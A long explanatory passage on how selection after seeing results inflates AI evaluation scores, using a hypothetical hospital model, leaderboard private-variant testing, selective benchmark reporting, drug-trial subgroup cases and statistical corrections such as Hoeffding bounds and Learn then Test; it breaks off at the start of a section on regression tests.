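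METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change any of its conclusions. An auditor would want to ask OpenAI the same questions about the scores it supplied.

### The best of twenty scores

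The hospital made only one of its nine choices after seeing the results, so we can calculate how that choice affected the score. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true rate. With 100 outputs of each kind and a true rate of 80%, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A single score is as likely to fall below the true rate as above it, but the highest of twenty is almost certain to be above it. If the true rate is 80% and scores out of 100 follow a bell curve, the highest of twenty will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or about 87.5%. The exact calculation for counts out of 100 gives 87.2%.

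A single kind of paperwork has a 13% chance of a false pass, so all twenty kinds stay below 85% with probability (1 − 0.1285)²⁰, or about 6%. This leaves the 94% chance of at least one false pass. The next table repeats both calculations for other numbers of kinds, again assuming a true rate of 80%.

| Kinds of paperwork tried | Average best score | Chance that at least one reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|
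| 1 | 80.0% | 13% |
| 5 | 84.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 86.0% | 75% |
| 20 | 87.2% | 94% |
| 100 | 89.4% | over 99.9% |

The first five kinds of paperwork add almost five points to the best score, while going from twenty kinds to a hundred adds only about two. The table's figures depend on luck in one kind being independent of luck in another. If the hospital used the same 100 patients for every kind, an easy set of patients would raise all the scores together, and the highest would stand out less from the rest.

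When the hospital tests 100 new referral letters, the score will typically fall by about seven points, back to about 80%, even though the model is the same. Staff could easily conclude that the supplier had made the model worse. Because this does sometimes happen, they can check by also retesting the kind of paperwork that scored lowest. The lowest of twenty scores will average about 72%, so if the model is unchanged, the score on a new test should be about eight points higher. If the model had become worse at everything, that score would probably not rise.

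The hospital should also report the new score separately. If it combines the 100 new letters with the 100 old ones, the combined score will average 83.6%, because the old, lucky letters still make up half of the total.

### Correcting for options listed in advance

If the hospital wrote down all twenty kinds before the trial, it can correct for having searched among them without collecting new data. The simplest correction uses Hoeffding's inequality: for *n* independent results that each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true rate by *t* or more is at most *e*^(−2*nt*²).

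With *k* options, the chance that at least one of the scores exceeds its own true rate by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the tolerated error, and solving for *t* gives the margin:

*t* = √( ln(*k*/δ) / (2*n*) )

With 100 outputs and a 5% chance of error tolerated, the margin is 12 points for one option and 17 for twenty. The hospital subtracts the margin from whichever score it reports. If the best of twenty scores is 87%, the hospital can claim a true rate of at least 70%, which is correct but well below the pass mark. The correction is valid even if the twenty true rates differ or the scores for different kinds depend on one another, as long as the outputs within each kind are independent.

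Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it does not use the fact that success rates near 100% vary less than those near 50%. With its 17-point margin, even 100 acceptable letters out of 100 could not establish 85%, because the lower bound would be only 83%. The exact binomial calculation is less strict. If the hospital had named only referral letters, it would need 92 acceptable letters out of 100 to claim 85% with a 5% tolerated error. If it divides the 5% equally among twenty kinds, it needs 95. Methods for choosing a model's operating limits use refinements of the same idea.

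The formula also shows how much more grading is needed when the hospital searches among options. To get the margin down to 5 points, it needs about 600 outputs if it has one option and about 1,200 of each kind if it has twenty, or 24,000 in all. It would be much less work to grade 100 of each kind, choose the best, and then grade 600 new letters, for a total of 2,600. The correction is most useful when the hospital already has the data or cannot easily get more.

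### Options that nobody listed

The correction can handle a long list of options. Suppose the hospital had listed every combination of twenty kinds of paperwork, three patient groups, four prompts and two grading rules. With 100 outputs for each of these 480 combinations, the margin would rise only to 21 points.

The correction fails when there was no list, because nobody knows what *k* is. The number of tests in the provider's records is only a minimum. Vaccaro draws on the "garden of forking paths", statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's phrase for the many reasonable analyses open to a researcher. Someone who runs only one analysis may still have chosen it because of how the data looked, and would have run another if the data had looked different. At the hospital, a manager might notice a run of good drafts to cardiologists, decide to count only letters to cardiologists, and calculate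 a single score. The records would show one test, but the manager would have counted letters to surgeons if those had looked better.

Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. She does not consider it misconduct to try fifteen prompts before settling on one, but readers need to know because the researcher may have kept the prompt that gave the expected result. This disclosure gives an auditor a lower limit for *k*.

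A buyer who has only a score can work backwards to estimate how many options the provider would have needed for luck to be a plausible explanation. Suppose the provider claims 85% and the true rate is just below that. A score of 95 out of 100 would arise by luck about once in 640 tests, so it remains convincing at the 5% level if the provider had up to 32 options. A score of 98 remains convincing even with 3,000 options, while a score of 87 isn't convincing even if the provider had only one.

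This calculation cannot protect a buyer if the provider changed the cases or the grades after seeing the results, because anyone who can find excuses to discard failures can reach 100% with any model. It also cannot make a sealed test set reliable if developers keep submitting new versions and adjusting them to the scores.

### When the model really is better at some jobs

The hospital example assumes that the model is equally good at every task, but providers often have reason to believe that it is better at some than others. If the model's true success rate is 95% on referral letters and 80% on everything else, letters will almost always score highest. Their score will then be about right on average, because luck hardly affected the choice.

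Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose the true rates of the twenty kinds are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the standard error of each score. The best score will then average about 90% and the true rate behind it about 85%, so about half of that score's lead over the average is luck.

The hospital can estimate this proportion from its own results. If the twenty scores differed only by luck, their variance (the standard deviation squared) would be about 16. If the variance is actually 32, about half of it comes from real differences, and the hospital should expect the winner to keep about half of its lead in a fresh test. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It requires all twenty scores, so a buyer who sees only the winning score cannot make it, and even twenty scores give only a rough estimate of the variance.

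Public leaderboards usually show the scores of many models, so researchers can measure the selection effect there. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it for 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on it, and noted how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They scaled the average excess down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. They estimated that luck had inflated the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven benchmarks.

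Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times, choosing a winner on the first half and scoring it again on the second. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks before correction and 0.73 after. The uncorrected error is larger than it would be for a full benchmark, because each half has fewer tasks.

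On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 real software problems, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.9 points of this was luck. The hospital's seven points are a much larger error, partly because it graded only 100 outputs of each kind, not 500. The leaderboard's entries also differ in real ability, and because they all attempt the same tasks, an easy set of tasks helps an entry's rivals too.

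Even 0.9 points matters to anyone who claims a record, because seven of the 13 increases in the top SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 were smaller than that. It matters less to a buyer with a pass mark, unless the score is very close to that mark. Small benchmarks are a bigger concern for the buyer, since the two largest corrections, 3.86 and 3.07 points, were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. A benchmark needs about four times as many tasks to halve the inflation.

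Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overcorrect and that it does not address the biases selective reporting can introduce. The method requires the results of every model that competed, but a leaderboard may show only some of them.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers calculate each model's rating from the votes, much as chess federations rate players from their games. In early 2025, some providers tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published the rating of only one.

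Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice using records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also sampled the live site from January to March 2025 to identify unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

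As with the hospital, Singh and colleagues' main argument is that the highest of several ratings is too high on average, because each variant's measured rating is its true strength plus some luck. They add that a provider with a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger rival if it is allowed to submit many variants and the rival submits only one.

Singh and colleagues found it harder to establish how large the advantage is. They simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200. According to their summary, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points, but according to a later passage, testing twenty raised it by about 50. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect depends on how much the simulated ratings vary, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates an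 advantage of only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

LMArena's objection to the simulation is sound, and the estimates in the paper are too inconsistent to use. But Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

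LMArena replied that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, so they did not show a substantial difference in performance. This is true, as one would expect of identical copies, but a provider that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the margin of error. The 17-point gap is a poor estimate of the usual benefit, because it comes from a single pair whose margins of error overlap.

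A better defence is that voting continues after a model's release. LMArena points out that the new votes are not subject to selection, so the luck in the rating shrinks as they accumulate. This resembles the hospital's fresh test, except that the rating may combine old and new results. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the model had 2,000 votes before release and the rating weights all votes equally, about half of the original luck would remain when LMArena removed the label.

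LMArena also argues that helping providers find their best model is good. That is fair when the variants really differ, but it doesn't justify publishing the rating used to choose the model as an unbiased measurement. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few preferred companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its own product. By LMArena's count, Cohere tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Even if every provider had equal access, readers of the leaderboard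 still wouldn't know how many variants a provider had tested to get each rating.

Private variants give providers another advantage, because each one collects prompts from real users. When Singh and colleagues increased their own submissions from one variant to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained models on such data. When they raised its share of the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Unlike luck, an advantage from training towards the leaderboard's prompts would not fade with new votes on similar prompts.

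Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every result permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider may test at once. Publishing every result would give readers the *k* they need for a correction. LMArena replied that it had always published results only for publicly available models, and its September 2025 policy still restricts the leaderboard to generally available models.

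### Benchmarks that developers leave out

Developers can also choose among benchmarks. Suppose a new model and its main rival are equally good, and the developer compares them on 20 benchmarks. The new model will lead on about ten of them by luck. If the developer publishes only those ten results, the new model will seem to lead on every benchmark, although every published score is accurate.

Developers can choose from many benchmarks. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) collected 416 candidate benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just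 one model. The most popular benchmark, a set of mathematics competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others put it under headings such as reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Under the audit, relabeling a benchmark after seeing the score counts as changing its use.

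These figures show that developers had wide freedom to choose benchmarks, but not how often they used it to hide bad results. A benchmark might appear in only one announcement because it was new or suited a specialised model. Baack and colleagues studied announcements and left out the longer technical documents, which may contain further scores. They think developers probably ran more benchmarks than they highlighted, but they had no access to the internal results.

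*The Benchmark Trap* quotes more direct testimony about Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. When results are compiled this way, each score may be correct for the version that produced it, but no single version produced them all. A customer can use only one version at a time, so a claim that the model is fit for deployment has to name that version.

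A developer can also build its own benchmark. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, Anthropic highlighted the results of its model Claude Fable 5 on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark it had developed. Baack and colleagues found that OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks of its own in 2025. Building a benchmark may be the only way to test a new capability, but the developer then controls almost every row of the audit, including the tasks, the metric and the grading.

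Selective reporting matters especially for qualities that customers cannot easily check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared recent model releases and found that developers who reported on social bias used either BBQ-accuracy alone or BBQ-accuracy and one other bias metric. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers vary considerably in how they report their tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A reader comparing two models on these points may find that one report omits what the other includes.

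A missing score does not always mean a bad result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that its comparison leaves out organisations that publish no technical reports, however capable their models may be. A small developer may have lacked the money to run a test. A buyer can ask the developer for a list of every benchmark it ran on the model, with dates and scores, and can run any missing test that is relevant to the intended use.

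## Restricting the intended use to where the model did well

A provider that knows where its model does badly may decide to sell it only for a deployment niche, a restricted set of tasks, users or conditions that leaves those cases out. Engineers often restrict systems this way. A company may let its driving system operate only on mapped motorways in dry weather, and have a human drive the rest of the time. The designers of a program that classifies skin photographs may make it abstain when its confidence is low, so that a doctor looks at the photograph instead. These restrictions narrow the claim to something the system may be able to do and leave the hard cases to somebody else, without making the system any better at driving or diagnosis.

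Developers usually have to choose the niche after seeing results, because they can rarely guess which roads or photographs will cause errors. Their choice is therefore subject to the same selection effect as the hospital's choice of referral letters.

### Conditions for a legitimate niche

Suppose 80 of the hospital's 100 new referral letters are acceptable, short of the 85% pass mark. Staff find that 54 of the 60 letters for patients with one illness were acceptable, but only 26 of the 40 for patients with several. They propose to use the model only for patients with one illness.

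Restricting the intended use works only if the hospital can tell which letters belong to the niche before it knows how they turn out. The number of illnesses is in the patient's record, so software can check it before the model writes anything. "Straightforward letters" would be a bad niche if graders decided which letters were straightforward after reading the drafts, because they would tend to call a case complicated when the draft was poor. The niche would have an excellent score, but nobody could tell whether the next letter belonged to it. An abstaining classifier avoids this problem because it calculates its confidence without using the right answer.

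The hospital must also be able to enforce the limit. Staff can easily ignore a sentence in the manual, but the record system could be set not to offer a draft for a patient with a second diagnosis. The software will still let through some patients whose other illnesses nobody entered. The hospital should therefore test letters for all the patients the software lets through, including those an expert would have excluded after studying each case.

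The description of the restricted use should include the share of cases it excludes. Here doctors would still write 40% of the letters themselves. A provider can often raise a model's score by excluding more cases, so a buyer needs both the score and the excluded share to judge whether the model is worth having.

An experiment by Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, shows how much the excluded share can matter. They used the results of seven laboratory tests on each chemical to predict the result of an eighth. When they made a prediction for every chemical, 1.19% of the predictions were wrong. They then predicted only when the seven results seemed to settle the eighth, and otherwise used the real result of the eighth test. Errors fell to 0.027% of all chemicals. But they had predicted only 0.66% of the chemicals, and all the errors were among those, which works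 out to an error rate of about 4% on the chemicals they predicted, higher than when they predicted every chemical. Mansouri and Arai recommend that benchmark reports state what fraction of cases the evidence settles and what it would cost to settle the rest.

Finally, the hospital has to confirm on new cases that the model does well in the narrower use, because its staff could also have sorted the letters by age, clinic or length of record, and they would have proposed whichever division looked best. If the model drafts 100 new letters for patients with one illness, the hospital again needs 92 acceptable ones.

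### A subgroup that failed its new trial

Medicine has long dealt with intended uses chosen after the results were known. When a drug trial has disappointing results, its sponsor can search them for a group of patients who did better on the drug, then propose the drug only for that group.

Interferon gamma-1b is a protein that the company InterMune sold as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Raghu, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *A placebo-controlled trial of interferon gamma-1b in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned 330 patients to the drug or a placebo. The drug had no significant effect on the trial's main measure, the time until the disease progressed or the patient died. Fewer patients died on the drug (10%) than on the placebo (17%), according to *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*,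 a review of treatments. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing, was 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) describes a further analysis that InterMune's chief executive asked for. Among patients with mild to moderate disease, 6 of 126 had died on the drug and 21 of 128 on the placebo, a reduction of about 70% (p = 0.004). But the analysts knew who had received the drug, and they didn't correct for the number of analyses they ran. At a 5% error rate, the simple correction for multiple tests would accept a p-value of 0.004 only if they had run twelve or fewer. A witness later testified that the chief executive had said he would "cut that data and slice it" until he got the results he was looking for.

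In an August 2002 press release, the company announced that the drug "reduces mortality by 70%" in these patients. In 2009 a jury convicted the chief executive of wire fraud over the release. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former InterMune CEO Sentenced for False & Misleading Statements*, most sales of the drug were for lung fibrosis, at about $50,000 per patient per year, although regulators had not approved it for that disease.

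The deaths outside the subgroup gave readers a reason to doubt the result. If the death counts for the subgroup and the whole trial cover the same period, about ten of the 36 sicker patients on the drug died, compared with about seven of 40 on the placebo. Anyone who believed that the drug helped the subgroup should also have suspected that it harmed sicker patients. Luck was a simpler explanation for both differences. The overall difference in deaths shrank as the company followed the patients for longer. BioWorld, a trade publication, reported 26 deaths among 162 patients on the drug and 36 among 168 on the placebo, with a p-value of 0.17. InterMune still cited the results for patients with mild to moderate disease.

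InterMune then paid for a trial of that subgroup, called INSPIRE. King, Albera and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of interferon gamma-1b on survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, enrolled 826 patients with mild to moderate disease at 81 centres and gave 551 of them the drug and 275 a placebo. They ended the trial early because the drug showed no sign of even the smallest benefit they were looking for. By then, 80 patients on the drug (15%) and 35 on the placebo (13%) had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died, was 1.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.71. The drug might still have reduced deaths by up to 23%, but a reduction of 70% was far outside the interval.

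King and colleagues also describe an earlier meta-analysis that pooled 390 patients from three trials. In the pooled data, the death rate on the drug was less than half the rate in the comparison group (p = 0.0003). This was not independent support for the effect on survival, because 85% of the patients came from the trial in which that effect had first appeared. The hospital would make the same mistake if it pooled its new letters with the old ones.

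### A subgroup that passed

The other case concerns two old drugs that widen blood vessels, isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine. The Vasodilator Heart Failure Trial, or V-HeFT, randomly assigned 642 men with heart failure to the combination, the drug prazosin, or a placebo. After an average of 2.3 years, 38.7% had died on the combination, 49.7% on prazosin and 44.0% on the placebo. *Medical Management and Device-Based Therapies in Chronic Heart Failure*, a review, describes these differences as not statistically significant. However, *Isosorbide dinitrate-hydralazine improves outcomes in African Americans with heart failure* (Colvin-Adams and Taylor, 2007) reports that the risk of death in the first two years was 34% lower on the combination than on the placebo.

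About 28% of the men were African American. Researchers later compared outcomes by ethnicity. Both black and white men had survived longer on the combination than on the placebo, but the difference was statistically significant only for black men (p = 0.04). A second trial, V-HeFT II, compared the combination with the drug enalapril. White men survived longer on enalapril, while black men did about equally well on either treatment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *African-American Heart Failure Trial* (2010), doctors treated such subgroup findings as exploratory.

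The African-American Heart Failure Trial, or A-HeFT, was designed to confirm the finding. *Combination of isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine in blacks with heart failure* (2004) reports its results for 1,050 black patients with advanced disease, who received either the combination or a placebo in addition to standard treatment. The paper reports that 6.2% of patients on the combination died, compared with 10.2% on the placebo (hazard ratio 0.57). The researchers ended this trial early too, this time because too many patients were dying on the placebo. Patients on the combination were also less likely to go to hospital with heart failure and reported a better quality of life.

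| | Interferon gamma-1b | Isosorbide dinitrate with hydralazine |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 330 patients | 642 patients |
| Group found afterwards | mild to moderate disease | African American men |
| p-value in that group | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| New trial | INSPIRE, 826 patients | A-HeFT, 1,050 patients |
| Deaths on the drug | 15% | 6.2% |
| Deaths on the placebo | 13% | 10.2% |

A-HeFT showed that the combination works for Black patients, but it enrolled no one else, so it could not show that the combination works less well for other patients. *Heart Failure Medical Therapy*, a review for cardiologists, notes that nobody has replicated the result in a wider population. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless approved the combination only for patients who identify as Black, as *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* recounts. The evidence for that restriction was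 still the retrospective comparison.

To show that a model is fit for a narrower use, it is enough that the model passes a new test on that use. But the people excluded may lose something useful if nobody checks whether the model would also work for them. If the hospital confirms its model on patients with one illness, it still does not know that the model fails for patients with two. It could grade a few more letters for patients with two illnesses before excluding them for good.

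### What the two drugs show about AI systems

Two trials are too few to show how often subgroup findings hold up, and these were not chosen at random. But for these two, the strength of the original evidence did not predict which finding would hold up, since the one with a p-value of 0.004 failed and the one with 0.04 passed. Earlier support did not predict it either, because both findings had some. V-HeFT II agreed with the heart finding, and an 18-patient study had found that interferon improved lung function.

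Both niches also met most of the conditions for legitimacy. Doctors can measure a patient's lung capacity before treatment and prescribe accordingly, so the interferon subgroup was easy to recognise and the restriction was easy to enforce. The subgroup failed only when researchers tried to confirm that the drug worked in it.

Listing subgroups in advance does not by itself remove the selection effect. When discussing leronlimab, a drug that the company CytoDyn tested against COVID-19, the FDA warned that focusing on the most favourable of many subgroups can exaggerate a drug's benefit even if the company specified them all beforehand.

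Some differences between drugs and AI make a model's niche more plausible. A model has more opportunities for error with a letter about five illnesses than with a letter about one, so it is easy to believe that it would do worse. The hospital also doesn't need a placebo group, because it compares the model's success rate with a pass mark, not with another group's results. However, a drug is the same molecule in both trials, whereas a provider may change its model or prompt between choosing the niche and testing it.

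Confirmation also takes very different amounts of time in the two cases. Researchers screened the first INSPIRE patient in December 2003 and stopped the treatment in March 2007. The hospital might be able to collect and grade 100 new letters in a few weeks, so it has much less excuse for relying on the results that suggested the restricted use.

### Learn then Test

A provider often has several possible limits to choose from, such as the confidence below which a model should abstain. It could choose one limit and test it on new cases, but if that one fails, it has to start again. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to test many limits on the same set of new cases, called the calibration set. The user first decides on the largest acceptable risk, α, and the tolerated error, δ. The method then has four steps:

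1. List the candidate limits before looking at the calibration results.
2. For each limit, assume that its true risk is above α, and calculate a p-value. For a simple error rate, this is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α.
3. Correct for the number of limits tested. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides δ by that number and keeps only the limits whose p-values are no larger than the result.
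4. Use any limit that remains. If none does, don't offer the system at that level of risk.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every limit that passes has a true risk of at most α. This guarantee covers all the passing limits at once, so the user can look at the results and pick the most useful one. This is one of the few cases in which choosing after seeing the results does not weaken the guarantee, because the correction already accounts for the search over limits.

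Suppose the hospital's software gives each draft a confidence score between 0 and 1, and passes on only drafts that reach a threshold. Doctors write the other letters themselves. The hospital will accept errors in at most 15% of the drafts it passes on, with a tolerated error of 5%. It lists five thresholds and grades 400 new drafts.

| Threshold | Drafts passed on | Share excluded | Errors among drafts passed on | p-value |
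|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 70% | 7 (5.8%) | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 220 | 45% | 18 (8.2%) | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 280 | 30% | 31 (11.1%) | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 340 | 15% | 49 (14.4%) | 0.42 |
| 0 (no abstention) | 400 | 0% | 80 (20.0%) | over 0.99 |

With five thresholds, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and only the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8 pass. The hospital would choose 0.8 because it excludes fewer letters than 0.9. The threshold of 0.5 has an observed error rate below 15%, but a model with a true rate of exactly 15% would do at least as well in 42% of such tests.

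The hospital could do better with fixed sequence testing. It would test the thresholds from strictest to most lenient, compare each p-value with the full 0.05, and stop at the first failure. The thresholds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would then pass, so the software could handle 70% of the letters instead of 55%. This method is valid only if the hospital chooses the order without looking at the calibration results. Starting with the strictest threshold is sensible because one would expect fewer errors among drafts with higher confidence.

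Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to a program that recognises objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the 15% limit on errors and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding it. They used 5,000 photographs to test thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, leaving out any that would have admitted fewer than 25 photographs. In another experiment, with a program that classified small images, they limited both how often it wrongly rejected ordinary images as unfamiliar and how often its list of possible answers left out the right one. They again allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the limits. Over repeated random splits of the data, one version of the method exceeded them 10% of the time, so its guarantee was accurate in that experiment without being overcautious.

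### What the guarantee assumes

The method assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as the cases the system will handle later. If the hospital grades letters in summer and more complicated patients arrive in winter, the guarantee no longer applies. People might not notice, because the software may still report high confidence.

Even with a stable population, the guarantee covers only the average error rate over the drafts that the software passes on. If the error rate is 5% for adults and 40% for children, and one draft in ten is about a child, the average is 8.5%. The hospital could certify the threshold despite the high error rate for children. To protect children, it has to test the drafts about them separately or exclude those drafts.

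The guarantee also covers only the kind of error that the hospital measured. Mansouri and Arai showed this in a simulation where they knew the true relation between what a benchmark measured and what mattered in deployment. They used calibration data to build intervals meant to contain the correct value 95% of the time. The intervals contained the measured quantity 94.98% of the time, but an unmeasured quantity only 10.07% of the time. They had deliberately made the two quantities differ, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks. But the result illustrates why calibrating on factual errors does not let the hospital claim that specialists will find the letters useful.

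### Users who choose their own tasks

A provider may carefully define a narrow use for a model, but users also form their own ideas of what it can do. A doctor who has seen the model write ten good referral letters may ask it for advice on a dose.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples this way, with questions from 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions did not change anybody's estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would.

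Vafa and colleagues start with the formula for an ordinary benchmark score, which is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) over all questions *x*. Here *p*(*x*) is the fixed share of question *x* in the test, and *t*(*x*) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 when it does not. In use, people choose the questions based on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), the share of question *x* among the questions that people would give to model *f*.

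This change can reverse a comparison between two models. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. On any fixed test, the second model does at least as well. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may reasonably assume it can do easier ones. If the user gives it equal numbers of questions of all three kinds, it gets a third of them wrong. The weaker model makes no mistakes if its user knows to give it only arithmetic.

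Vafa and colleagues used their data to predict which questions people would give to various models. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a short interaction had made people too confident in them. A better benchmark score therefore need not mean fewer errors in use. The researchers inferred people's choices from survey answers and did not watch anyone delegate real work. The models are also old now, so the result does not show how well people judge the limits of current ones.

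Suppose a model succeeds on 92% of letters inside its niche and 60% of those outside it. If a quarter of requests come from outside, its overall success rate is 84%, which is below the hospital's pass mark. The hospital can block the outside requests it recognises. It should also record what doctors ask for, because doctors who have come to trust the model on easy letters may send it harder requests each month.

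### The same request in a different context

A model can also behave differently when the same request is part of a different task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They also asked the question on its own. They collected more than 1.2 million choices in total.

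In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, which gave 300 comparisons. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure was 31% even for life expectancy and democracy, the two traits the researchers classed as objective. Changing the context had a much larger effect than paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature.

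In another experiment, the researchers estimated how each model valued 50 outcomes, including lives saved in different regions. Each model's broad ranking of the outcomes stayed much the same across contexts, but the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

In their country experiment, Trhlik and colleagues also found that all five models favoured richer countries more than usual when they saw only the question, and less than usual in a video script. An evaluator who tests a model only with bare questions therefore measures its behaviour in one particular context, which users may rarely create, rather than its average across contexts.

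These experiments only measured preferences in writing tasks, so they don't show that the accuracy of referral letters would change in the same way. Objective questions were somewhat less sensitive to context than subjective ones, which is mildly reassuring for a hospital that mostly wants correct names and doses. But a referral letter also involves judgement, such as how urgent a case is and which symptoms to mention first. Those judgements might change if the model was only told to write a letter during testing, but the finished product asks it to write the letter while preparing a message to the patient's insurer. The hospital should therefore run its confirming test inside the finished product, with every instruction and document that the model will see in use.

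## Tests built or repaired after a model's failures

The hospital chose referral letters, and later patients with one illness, because the model had done well on them. Evaluators also do the opposite and build tests from cases that models failed. Benchmark builders write many questions and keep only those that current models miss. Developers turn a reported failure into a permanent test for every later version. Researchers studying a rare kind of misbehaviour alter a scenario until the misbehaviour appears.

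A provider can hardly use a test built or repaired after a model's failures to make that model look good. But the selection effect in the scores can still make a later version or a rival model look better than it is.

### Failures that go away by themselves

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so some of its failures are bad luck. Suppose the hospital's model drafts 1,000 letters. It always gets 700 right and 100 wrong, and it has an even chance on each of the other 200. On the first run it will fail about 200 letters and score about 80%. The staff collect the failed letters as a test for the next version.

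The model's score on this test is 0%, because the staff included only letters that it failed. If they run the same model again, it will pass about 50 of the 100 uncertain letters in the test and score about 25%. If the supplier had installed an update that did nothing between the two runs, the staff would probably credit the update. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time. The model will also fail about 50 of the uncertain letters that it passed on the first run, so its score on all 1,000 will still be about 80%. The staff won't notice these new failures, because their test leaves those letters out.

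If *p* is the model's chance of passing a given letter, its expected score when it retries the letters it failed is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the original letters, divided by the sum of (1 − *p*) over the same letters. The expected score is zero only if the model had no chance of passing any letter it failed.

The jump happens only once, since a third run would again give about 25%. The staff can therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one and count only the difference between their scores as improvement. They could also keep a letter only if the model fails it three times in a row. The test would then contain the 100 hopeless letters and about 25 uncertain ones, and the unchanged model would score about 10% on the next run.

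### Regression tests

Programmers also use "regression" to mean the return of an old fault. Suppose a doctor reports that the model left a penicillin allergy out of a letter. The hospital saves the patient's record and has every new version of the model draft that letter, to check that the letter includes the allergy.

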